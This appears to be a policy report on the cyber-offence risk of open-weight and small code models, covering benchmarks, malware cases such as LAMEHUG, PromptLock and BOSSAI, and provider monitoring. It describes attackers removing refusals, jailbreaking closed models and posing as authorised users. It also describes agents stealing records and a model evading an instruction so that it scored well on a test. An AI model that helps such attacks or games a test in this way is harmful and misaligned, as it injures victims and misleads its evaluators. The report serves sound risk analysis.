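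The gap widened with size in both families, but mostly among the smaller models. Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model, which can run on a workstation, had almost as wide a gap as the 72-billion one. An earlier 70-billion Llama was an exception to the trend. Its gap of about 44 points was slightly narrower than the 8-billion model's, because it already complied with 19% of the requests before anyone altered it.

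The raw scores overstate the skill of the smallest models. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing alone earns about 25%, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama scores only 36%. If guessing counts as zero skill, its gap shrinks to about 10 points and the gap for the 70-billion-parameter model in the table shrinks to about 39. The larger model's gap is then nearly four times as wide instead of about twice, which strengthens the case that stripping matters more for capable models.

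A high score on multiple-choice questions about hacking also doesn't show that a model can write working malware. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is a proxy and would be too high if models answer dangerous questions less accurately than harmless ones. Some methods of removing the safeguards also lowered the models' scores on ordinary trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 points, though one method barely affected them.

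The models are old, so their exact figures are a poor guide to current ones. The reasoning still applies, because a model that refuses nearly everything has a gap almost equal to its skill, and models have become more skilled. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model Anthropic had released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 is too large to run on a workstation, but it shows how far open models have come since the toolkit study.

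Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for dangerous capabilities with the safeguards removed. Soon afterwards, OpenAI did this for gpt-oss by training copies of the model for misuse and testing them, which it describes in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*.

### The misuse of closed models

Criminals use closed models too, so it is unclear how much these controls achieve. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of the account holders (560) had used Anthropic's models to develop malware. The researchers picked cases with enough detail to classify, so these figures do not show how common such misuse is.

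Keeping the weights secret does not make refusals reliable either. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of broadly effective jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *MAIAM* cites researchers who removed a closed model's protections through the service that let customers adapt it.

But the developer of a closed model can act on what it learns. Anthropic banned the accounts in the 832 cases and used its findings to improve automatic detection. On its most capable models, it now blocks some requests as they arrive, including those for ransomware, and sends riskier dual-use work through a programme that verifies security professionals. It also shares technical traces of attacks with governments and other companies. Z.ai could take most of these steps for customers of its GLM-5.2 service, but not for people who run the model themselves.

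These responses can come late. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations. Another group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had Claude rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. Anthropic disrupted both operations, but only after the attackers had taken large amounts of data. A banned user may also open another account or switch to an open model.

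Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells closed models and has an interest in showing that its controls work. It covers only the misuse that Anthropic noticed. Nobody can produce a comparable count for open models, because no one sees the requests. The many known cases involving Claude therefore cannot show that criminals prefer closed models, since they are known partly because Anthropic was monitoring use.

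## How capable small open models are at attack work

Large open-weight models can now find flaws in widely used software and write working exploits for them, though they trail the best closed models by several months. Small models are harder to judge because the main hacking tests of 2026 covered only models too big to run on a workstation.

When Meta's red-teamers tested Code Llama in 2023, some with malware experience doubted that difficulty writing code was holding attackers back. One noted that scripts and finished malware were already easy to find on public websites and criminal forums. This tester thought that even an expert malware developer would gain little from a language model, and that security software would easily catch the model's code if someone used it unchanged. This view has held up better for some stages of an attack than for others.

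### Which stages of an attack depend on new code

A gang that wants to extort money from a company may start by finding a flaw in software the company uses and writing an exploit for it. The gang then has to get into the network, run malware on the machines that matter, and avoid detection long enough to finish. To make a profit, it also has to negotiate with the victim and move the money without getting caught.

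A code model helps attackers most with work that consists of reading or writing programs. Finding a flaw often means reading code for mistakes, and exploits and malware are programs. Moving through a network also takes many small scripts, most of them like those administrators write. Code matters less for getting in if the attackers have bought a stolen password or fooled an employee, and it hardly matters for laundering a ransom.

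The red-teamers' argument still has some force for malware, which is what they were writing about. A criminal can use the same file-encrypting program on one victim after another. But security firms learn to recognise old malware, so new versions have some value. The espionage group that had Claude rebuild its malware after each detection evidently found a model useful for this.

Exploits are harder to reuse because they stop working on a computer once its owner installs the fix. Anyone attacking well-maintained machines therefore needs new exploits, which few people can write. A published fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs, but turning that clue into an exploit used to depend on what Anthropic calls scarce expertise in reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a program works from its finished form.

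Anthropic finds that the strongest models have largely removed this obstacle. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that the company offered only to selected defenders in April 2026, built 8 working exploits on its own from 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. These attacks gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The view that writing code isn't the real barrier no longer holds at the exploit stage for models this strong.

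### Finding flaws

Among open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has the most thoroughly documented hacking ability. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of this successor to GLM-5.2 because of what it could do. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company trained it to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own tests, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known flaws, ahead of two strong closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai also says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws in real software, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity.

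An outside comparison by Semgrep, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, was less favorable to GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* reported that the model matched Claude Opus 4.8, an older closed model, at about a seventh of the cost. Two newer closed models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, led the test. Semgrep had not yet explained the variation in GLM-5.3's results.

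Scores for finding flaws can also be too high because the model has seen the code before. The testing company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and gave GLM-5.3 the altered code. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Not all of these successes depended on memory, because the remembered code gave the model an early clue in some runs but only supported a finding it had already reached in others.

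Memorised code is a particular problem when testers plant the flaws, because a model that has memorised the original program can find the flaw by comparing the two versions. This doesn't work for flaws that were already in the original, which are the kind a real attacker looks for. Cutting off internet access doesn't solve the problem, since the memorised code is in the weights. In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output memorised code, but the model repeatedly output it and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memorised code too, so memorisation doesn't necessarily favour open models in a comparison.

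### Turning flaws into exploits

CAISI measured exploit writing directly in its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2. It used all 41 flaws in ExploitBench, the Chrome test that also supplied its ten refusal tasks. It set 16 goals, ranging from reproducing a crash to running the attacker's own code, and a model's score is the share of all these goals it reached. CAISI also gave the models 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which finding a hidden piece of text proves success. The table also includes two tests of ordinary programming. All figures are percentages.

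| Model | Exploit goals reached | Security puzzles solved | Public test of fixing software bugs | Private test of rewriting programs in another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4 | 39.3 | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 | 89.6 | 80.1 |

CAISI switched off the closed models' external filters for these tests, so the scores compare ability more fairly than its refusal tests did. GLM-5.2 reached a little over a third as many exploit goals as Mythos Preview. Its score of 21.4% includes partial progress, so it is not the share of flaws for which the model completed an exploit.

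The two programming columns give reason for caution about public tests. GLM-5.2 scored within six points of GPT-5.5 on the public test but 36 points behind it on the private one. Developers may have trained on the public problems or very similar ones, though the two tests also differ in other ways. Much of the evidence for small models' capability comes from public tests of this kind.

GLM-5.3 appears to have closed much of the gap in exploit writing. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits without human help. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they also quote a September assessment by CAISI that ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking. In Anthropic's test on known browser flaws, GLM-5.3 built exploits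 in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). If both had the same number of attempts, chance could easily explain the difference.

A success rate of 12% is more useful to an attacker than it sounds, since a failed attempt on a private copy of the software costs only time and computing. If every attempt had an independent 12% chance, the probability of at least one success in ten would be

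1 − (1 − 0.12)¹⁰ ≈ 72%.

The real figure for a particular flaw could be much lower or higher. An average of 12% could come from a few flaws that the model exploits nearly every time and many that it never exploits, in which case repeated attempts would add little.

A test on current software gives a better idea of the practical threat. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested GLM-5.3 on the patch gap, the period between the publication of a fix in a program's source code and its arrival on users' computers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) covers six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The model had only information that was public when each version came out. For all six, it produced a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the visitor opened the page.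 The team allowed up to 48 hours for each version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the whole project against Firefox cost more than $100,000, including early experiments and building a realistic offline test environment. That is at least $17,000 for each of the six versions. Ament and colleagues wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. The $1,000 figure is a fair estimate for somebody who already has a working set-up, but it is too low for a beginner, who would have to build one first and might not know how.

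The six successes were also not fully independent. Every attack on the most recent versions combined a flaw revealed by a newly published fix with the same second flaw, which was not yet public. The team reported the second flaw to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it in its 27 October release, so similar attacks should now be harder. GLM-5.3 can therefore break Firefox under favourable conditions, but it has so far failed to break Chrome, on which the team spent around $100,000. Ament and colleagues thought that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open model whose weights came out in November, might do better.

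### Carrying an attack through a network

An exploit may only get the attacker onto one machine. To test what a model can do next, researchers build a cyber range, a simulated network with flaws for the model to find and use. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published results from one range in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* An attack on this network takes 32 steps across about 20 machines in four sections, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

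AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another large open model, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest models at hacking. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked the skill for a particular hacking step or because they failed to keep track of a long plan.

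GLM-5.3 has since gone further in a different set of tests, run by Irregular. It completed three of 13 scenarios, which were based partly on real incidents, at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open model. Pogorelec reports that it moved between machines, wrote and repaired its own tools, and extracted the target data. It failed the other ten scenarios on every attempt, and one success in several attempts doesn't show that it can attack reliably. But the three successes involved sustained, connected work that a malware-writing test doesn't measure.

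AISI's test networks have nobody watching for intruders and no security software to interfere, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. Models also start with access to the network. A good result is therefore weak evidence that a model can break into a network or avoid detection, and no evidence that it can make money from an attack.

The absence of defenders matters more as an attack gets longer. If the owner of a defended network had an independent 5% chance of noticing the intruder at each of the 32 steps, the attacker would have about a 19% chance (0.95³²) of finishing unnoticed. Models also tend to make progress by trial and error, and on a real network each failed attempt is another chance to be noticed. Tests on undefended networks cannot settle whether security software would catch a model's code, as the red-teamers warned it would.

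However, conditions at some real victims are closer to those in the test. A small firm may have nobody looking at its alerts, so an attack that would fail at a bank could succeed there. AISI also expects that its results slightly understate what the open models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Because closed models usually reach a new level of ability first, the lag is roughly how long defenders have before anyone can download a model of similar ability. AISI estimated the lag by giving open and closed models the same 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application or breaking weak encryption, and matching each open model to the closed model it most resembled. The tasks have four levels of difficulty: 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner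 with 3 to 10 years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than 10 years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task.

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a model four months older, at all four levels. The top level has only eight expert tasks, though, so a single success or failure changes the score considerably. V4-Pro was about five months behind. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 lagged by nearly seven months, but AISI treats that as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed.

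CAISI's separate tests placed GLM-5.2's hacking ability near that of Opus 4.6, which supports the four-month figure. But GLM-5.2 had matched only models that came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In August, Epoch AI still considered open models less capable than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Researchers disagree about how far GLM-5.3 changed this. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it six or seven months behind closed models on an Epoch index of hacking ability. Its weights were published in August, so that would match it with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. In Anthropic's browser test, however, GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview performed almost equally well, which would make the lag about four months. Both findings could be right,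 since GLM-5.3 may be especially strong at browser exploits and weaker at other tasks in the index. A reasonable range for the best open models is four to seven months, with the longer lag more likely for complicated attacks.

Open models are also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models being compared solved every time, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 for either Claude model, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and the per-task costs do not show what a model would cost on tasks near the limit of its ability.

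### Models that fit on a workstation

None of these lags applies directly to a small model such as Qwen4-35B-A3B. AISI and CAISI wanted to find the limit of what open models could do, so they tested the strongest ones, which need data-centre hardware.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on a single consumer graphics card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and conversation. It cautioned that the true lag could be longer, because developers may tune small models to do well on particular tests.

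That estimate would put the best small models of December 2026 somewhere between the leading models of December 2025 and those of June 2026. For hacking, June 2026 is very hard to believe, because Mythos Preview had already been out for two months by then, and the much larger GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had trained for this work, did not come near it until August. December 2025 is more plausible. It would mean that a workstation model now hacks about as well as Opus 4.5, which is also roughly the level GLM-5.2 reached on AISI's network. But even that date is based on general tests that did not measure hacking, so a lag of a year or more seems the safer guess.

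Small models seem to have a good deal of knowledge about hacking. In the multiple-choice tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model did almost as well as the 72-billion-parameter version. Small models also score well on public programming tests. Neither result shows that they can sustain a long attack. Multiple-choice questions don't require a series of steps, and public programming tests can overstate ability, as they may have for GLM-5.2.

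Small differences in reliability become large ones over many steps. If a model completes each step with probability *p* and has to complete *n* steps in a row, its chance of finishing is *pⁿ*. Over 32 steps, a model that succeeds 98% of the time per step finishes in about 52% of its attempts. At 95% per step it finishes in 19%, and at 90% in about 3%. The formula is too pessimistic because real models can notice a mistake and try again, but weaker models may lack the skill to recover. A small model could come close to a large one on AISI's short tasks and still fall far behind on AISI's network.

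This suggests that small models help most with the stages of an attack that consist of short pieces of code the user can check. An inexperienced criminal could have one write a script, run it, paste back the error and ask for a correction, a use that one of Meta's red-teamers did consider a risk in 2023. The same model is much less likely to find a new flaw in a browser and turn it into a working attack. However, once the hardware is in place, its owner pays only for electricity and can leave it running on the problem for days.

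Attackers can also use larger models. Anyone who can pay for computing can use GLM-5.3 through a hosting company, and none of the providers that Ament and colleagues used, including Z.ai itself, blocked their work on Firefox. The researchers described the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. A criminal therefore has little reason to settle for a model that fits on a graphics card, unless privacy matters more than ability.

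The security company Forescout found that the models advertised on criminal forums performed poorly in its tests last year, and it left them out of its next round because it saw no convincing candidates. Its study of underground communities suggests that attackers are more interested in commercial and open-source models.

Researchers could replace much of this guesswork by testing a current 35-billion-parameter model, with its refusals removed, on AISI's 43 existing tasks at the two easier levels. Those tasks are fairly close to what a beginner might want from a model at home, and researchers could compare the model's lag on them directly with the four months for GLM-5.2.

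## Open models found in malware and attacks

Investigators have identified open-weight models in only a handful of real attacks. In most of these, the attackers could have done the model's work in other ways. The clearest exception is a lone hacker in Taiwan who turned to stripped models (copies with their refusals removed) after other models refused to help. There may be many more cases, because an attacker who runs a model on a private machine leaves little evidence for outsiders to find.

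Some prominent AI attacks provide no evidence about open models, because nobody has publicly identified the model used. In July 2026, hackers used AI agents to attack Taiwan's government for four days, cracking 85 accounts and taking 2,500 personnel records. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports that the agents were open-source, but agent software only connects a model to other programs, so open-source agents can run on a closed model. In *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group is confident that criminals used AI to write an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, partly because the code included an invented severity score. The group doubts that the model was Google's own Gemini but doesn't name another.

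### LAMEHUG and a model on Hugging Face

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found new malware in emails to government officials. The emails came from a hijacked account and carried a file disguised as a ministry document, according to Security Affairs' *LameHug*. CERT-UA called the malware LAMEHUG, and Google calls it PROMPTSTEAL.

Malware usually contains the commands it will run, but LAMEHUG got them by sending prewritten requests in ordinary language to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba code model small enough to run on a workstation. The model returned Windows commands for collecting details of the computer and copying the user's documents. LAMEHUG ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers. The model ran on a Hugging Face service, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) says the attackers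 probably accessed it with stolen keys.

CERT-UA attributed the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) that CERT-UA gave no reasons for the attribution. Google also names APT28, but without the "moderate confidence" qualification.

Google also describes LAMEHUG as the first malware it had seen query a language model in a live operation. This shows that the attackers used it on real targets, but not how much they stole. Later versions were better disguised, so the attackers evidently thought it worth developing. *Analyzing LAMEHUG*, a summary from the threat-tracking site OffSeq, suggests that they were mainly testing the idea.

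The model contributed little, since a competent malware author could have written the same commands into the program. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* quotes an IBM advisory suggesting that attackers could use a model to change tactics during an attack without sending new malware, and that such malware might be harder for security software to detect. Leaving the commands out of the file may well make detection harder, but LAMEHUG's requests were fixed in advance, so this version had little ability to change tactics.

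The attackers probably did not need to remove Qwen's refusals either, since these were dual-use requests that an administrator might make when making an inventory of an office's computers.

Open weights made little difference to this attack because the attackers used the model through a hosted service, as they could have done with a closed model. But they did affect who could intervene, since Hugging Face could cancel the stolen keys while Alibaba had no control over a copy running on another company's service. If Hugging Face shut the attackers out, they could also move the same model to their own server.

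### PromptLock and a local model

In August 2025, the security company ESET found PromptLock, a program that sent its requests to a local copy of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks*, the model wrote scripts to search a computer's files, copy them out and encrypt them. PromptLock also had the model check the files for personal information and write a ransom note.

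ESET announced PromptLock as the first AI-powered ransomware but suspected that it was only a proof of concept. Its feature for destroying data seemed unfinished, the payment address appeared to belong to Bitcoin's anonymous creator, and ESET's monitoring had found no attacks. Researchers at New York University had in fact built PromptLock as a prototype.

PromptLock therefore shows what attackers could do, but it isn't evidence that anyone has been harmed. Because the model writes new scripts for each attack, security software has less familiar code to recognise. ESET thought this could make detection much harder if criminals did it well. The attackers can run the 20-billion-parameter model on their own server, so the victim's computer doesn't have to be powerful enough to run it. Defenders could still block the connection to that server, but no AI company could close the attackers' account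 or cancel their key.

### Chatbots sold to criminals

Criminals also sell each other chatbots for writing phishing messages and malware. The best known is WormGPT, whose seller said in 2023 that it was built on GPT-J, a small open model from the research group EleutherAI. Other sellers later reused the name. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks traced one WormGPT product to Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, and another to Grok, a closed model from xAI. So buyers and researchers can't tell from the name whether a chatbot uses an open model.

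Google Threat Intelligence Group followed English- and Russian-language forums and concluded that the market for these tools had matured during 2025. Sellers offered free versions with advertisements and charged subscriptions for more features. They marketed nearly all the notable tools as able to help with phishing. Sellers' claims are better evidence of demand than of quality, and the models from criminal forums that Forescout tested performed poorly. The tools may be most useful for phishing, because writing a persuasive email takes much less technical skill than writing a working exploit.

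Better open models could make these products unnecessary. A ransomware analyst at the security company Halcyon told Axios in June 2026 that attackers could now download GLM-5.2 and build their own versions. That would take data-centre hardware, though a smaller model might be enough for phishing. The same article, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, quotes a less worried consultant at GuidePoint Security, who said that much of the AI-generated malware seen in real use was not very good and that few criminals had the skill to use AI at a much larger scale.

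### Stripped models in the BOSSAI attacks

The most detailed case of an attacker privately running models stripped of their refusals became public in November 2026. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, a report by the security company's research unit, describes a single operator in Taiwan who directed 12 AI agents at hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The operator built the system with commercial models, which repeatedly refused to look for flaws or exploit them. Replies from several of these models included requests for proof that the work was legal. Chinese open-source models also refused, and their replies included lectures on cyber law. The operator then switched to stripped models run locally.

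The refusals made the attacks harder. Acronis found that the local models were less effective than the commercial ones, short of computing power and prone to mistakes. The agents also produced more material than one person could easily handle. They were told not to bother the operator, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they classified it as outside their task. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) adds that the agents could not communicate with each other, so the operator pasted one agent's output into another by hand.

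Even so, the agents got into systems or collected data at about ten organisations in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand. They took emergency dispatch records for seven districts of Taipei, including the times and street-level locations of incidents. They also took data from three Thai universities, after picking out 489 possible targets at 45 institutions. Several other attempts failed, including one to guess passwords for the sign-on page of Taiwan's national fire agency.

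Some of the successes needed little skill. A company that supplies fire-dispatch technology had left a default password on its database, and a Taipei fire department platform showed patient records without a login.

Open weights mattered more here than in the LAMEHUG attacks because they gave the operator a way around the refusals. The added harm is harder to judge. Hackers have long used automated scanners to find default passwords and unprotected pages, so the operator might have reached some of the same victims without a model. Acronis also cannot say whether the commercial models would have helped if the operator had given them false proof of permission.

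Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* links BOSSAI to an investigation into ambulance data allegedly sold to funeral homes. The authorities have identified three suspects and detained two. Acronis had traced the attacks to one person, and it is unclear how that person is connected to the three suspects.

### Attackers who mix open and closed models

Other attackers have used open models alongside closed ones. The security company CrowdStrike studied four hacking groups active between May and August 2026. They mostly used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek's open-weight models. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED, says that one group broke into at least 15 health care organisations in Argentina. That group used two Claude models and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is too large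 to run on a workstation. Another group broke into government targets in Brazil and Colombia, mainly with Claude Opus 4.8, and also used DeepSeek Chat.

All four groups got around the models' safeguards, often by claiming that the work was authorised. They also switched between models to exploit differences in what each refused. This contrasts with the BOSSAI operator's experience and suggests that refusals hold back some attackers much more than others. These groups had less need for stripped models because they could get help from models with refusals intact.

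According to Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, the groups targeted common weaknesses that the victims could have fixed, and used no new exploits. They almost always used older models. For attacks like these, it may matter little that the best open models are several months behind the best closed ones.

In October 2026, a group that CrowdStrike links to China and calls Vapor Panda ran a larger campaign using agent software called ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model, according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). It targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days. KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026), a German account of the findings, reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them, including the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, where the intrusions were extensive.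 Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) cautions that the published accounts cite no confirmation from a government or a victim.

Nine out of 200 is 4.5%, and BOSSAI's success rate was also low. The figures don't show which models were better, because the attackers differed in skill and chose different targets. The count of nine may also be too low, because it includes only break-ins CrowdStrike could confirm.

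It is unclear whether any of these groups ran DeepSeek's models on their own machines or paid for a hosted service. In either case, open weights may have made the attacks cheaper. CrowdStrike concluded that the main obstacle to larger AI-run campaigns is the cost of tokens, not the difficulty of building the software (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). At the prices in AISI's network tests, about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost as much as one with Claude, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

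### What a provider can see and stop

When attackers use a closed model, its provider can investigate the misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so closed models can also give attackers unreliable results, as open models stripped of their safety tuning do.

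Anthropic could read the group's requests, ban its accounts and notify the organisations affected. Acronis could reconstruct the BOSSAI attacks only because it found the operator's server. No company could monitor the local models or switch them off.

A provider may still act too late for the first victims. SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026) recounts an earlier case in which one person used Claude Code to steal data from 17 organisations over about three months in 2025. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. The operation had already done serious harm when Anthropic disrupted it.

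Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program designed to have Gemini rewrite its code to avoid recognition by antivirus software, while the program was still unable to break into a computer. Google also used what it learned to improve Gemini's refusals and filters. Alibaba could make similar improvements to a new version of Qwen, but LAMEHUG's operators could keep using the old one.

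Attackers can prepare for losing access to a closed model. ESET discovered PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sent Gemini a description of the screen and got back the next tap or swipe. The malware's operators could send new access keys to infected phones, so cancelling one key would not necessarily have stopped it. Google Threat Intelligence Group disabled the resources behind PROMPTSPY, but it found other groups pooling accounts and registering new ones automatically.

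Bans are even weaker when the hosted model is open. Someone banned from Gemini cannot get it from a rival company, but several companies may host the same open model, so an attacker banned by one can move to another without changing much.

Attackers can also take over a model that someone else is running. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that hijacks models left exposed on the internet and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. The owner may notice the extra activity, but the developer of an open model running on the owner's machine does not see it.

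### Why the record is incomplete

Several of these cases are public only because the attackers were careless. The BOSSAI operator's server held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, and anyone who found the server could read them. Vapor Panda's control server exposed its agents' transcripts from time to time, and all four groups in CrowdStrike's earlier study left their systems open. More careful attackers are probably missing from the record. If they are also more skilled, the known cases understate what attackers can do with these models.

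Investigators are also more likely to identify a model when malware contacts it during an attack. LAMEHUG and PromptLock both contained the name of the model they used. A criminal who has a local model write ordinary malware in advance need not leave this evidence in the finished program. At most, an analyst might notice that the code's style looks machine-made, as Google's researchers did with the exploit whose model they could not identify. Most programmers use these models to write code in advance, so this may well be the most common criminal use too.

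Even a large collection of attackers' requests can leave out local models. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyzes logs that Cisco's security researchers gathered from attackers' own computers. Such logs could in principle reveal private use, but the analysis covers cloud-based AI, including Claude Code and Gemini.

A simple calculation shows how far this could distort the record. The ratio of known hosted cases to known local ones is

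(hosted attackers × share discovered) / (local attackers × share discovered).

Suppose 100 attackers use hosted models and 100 use local ones, and investigators discover 20% of the hosted cases and 1% of the local ones. The public record would contain 20 hosted cases and one local case, even though both kinds of attack were equally common. Nobody knows the real discovery rates, so researchers cannot correct for the difference.

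Commercial interests can distort the record in the other direction. ESET, Acronis and CrowdStrike sell protection against attacks, and Anthropic and Google sell closed models that compete with open ones, so all of them can benefit from alarming reports. That doesn't make their findings false, and Acronis described the BOSSAI agents' failures at length. But headlines and summaries can overstate the evidence. Acronis says in its summary that attackers stole medical data from emergency services, but in its detailed account of the Taipei patient platform it says only that the records were exposed, as The Hacker News points out.

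Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports that some security experts think the alarm is excessive and that established security measures can largely control the threat. The known cases give this view some support, since many victims had weaknesses they could have fixed, but these cases are weaker evidence about attackers who were never caught.

Police may eventually fill part of this gap, because a seized computer can contain a local model and its saved conversations, which no AI company could supply. The Taiwanese investigation could provide such evidence if the suspects ran the BOSSAI agents.

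## Whether open release helps attackers or defenders more

Attackers and defenders can download the same code model, so the effect of publishing it depends on what each side could already do and which side makes better use of it. Releasing another small model probably adds little risk, because criminals already have similar models and plenty of other tools. The risk from the strongest open models is harder to judge. An unusual number of serious software flaws were reported in October 2026, but nobody has shown that open models were the cause.

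### What one more release adds

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating it in six steps, based on how security specialists analyse threats. The analyst identifies the threat and who might carry it out, the risk that exists without open models, and the defences that already limit that risk. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add risk, assesses how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

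Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six were incomplete. Those six may have been right about the dangers, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased those dangers.

For hacking, the team analysed only the automated search for software flaws, and in early 2024 it judged the marginal risk to be low. Free tools for this had existed for years, and the team knew of no malicious user who had succeeded in finding flaws with an open model. It noted that malware would need a separate analysis. The same steps can produce a rough analysis of malware risk for a small code model such as Qwen4-35B-A3B.

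Suppose the threat is an inexperienced criminal with one good graphics card who wants a program that steals passwords from small firms. (A state espionage agency would need a different analysis, since it employs people who can write such programs.) The criminal can already get finished malware from websites and forums, and closed models sometimes help. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of doubtful skill who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker gave vague instructions and presented the work as authorised. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, but none of these stopped the hacker for long. Uren thinks Qwen 3.6, which runs locally, could now provide the same automation, but reports no test of this.

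Existing defences against stolen passwords and malware include antivirus software, timely updates, and layers of security that can stop an attack after it gets past the first barrier. They work in much the same way whether a person or a model wrote the malware.

The new release helps a criminal only as far as it improves on the best tool they could already get. It is somewhat more skilled and reliable than last year's small models, which are still on people's disks. Compared with a closed model, it offers privacy and a way around refusals, as in the BOSSAI attacks. Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open models pose beyond that of closed ones.

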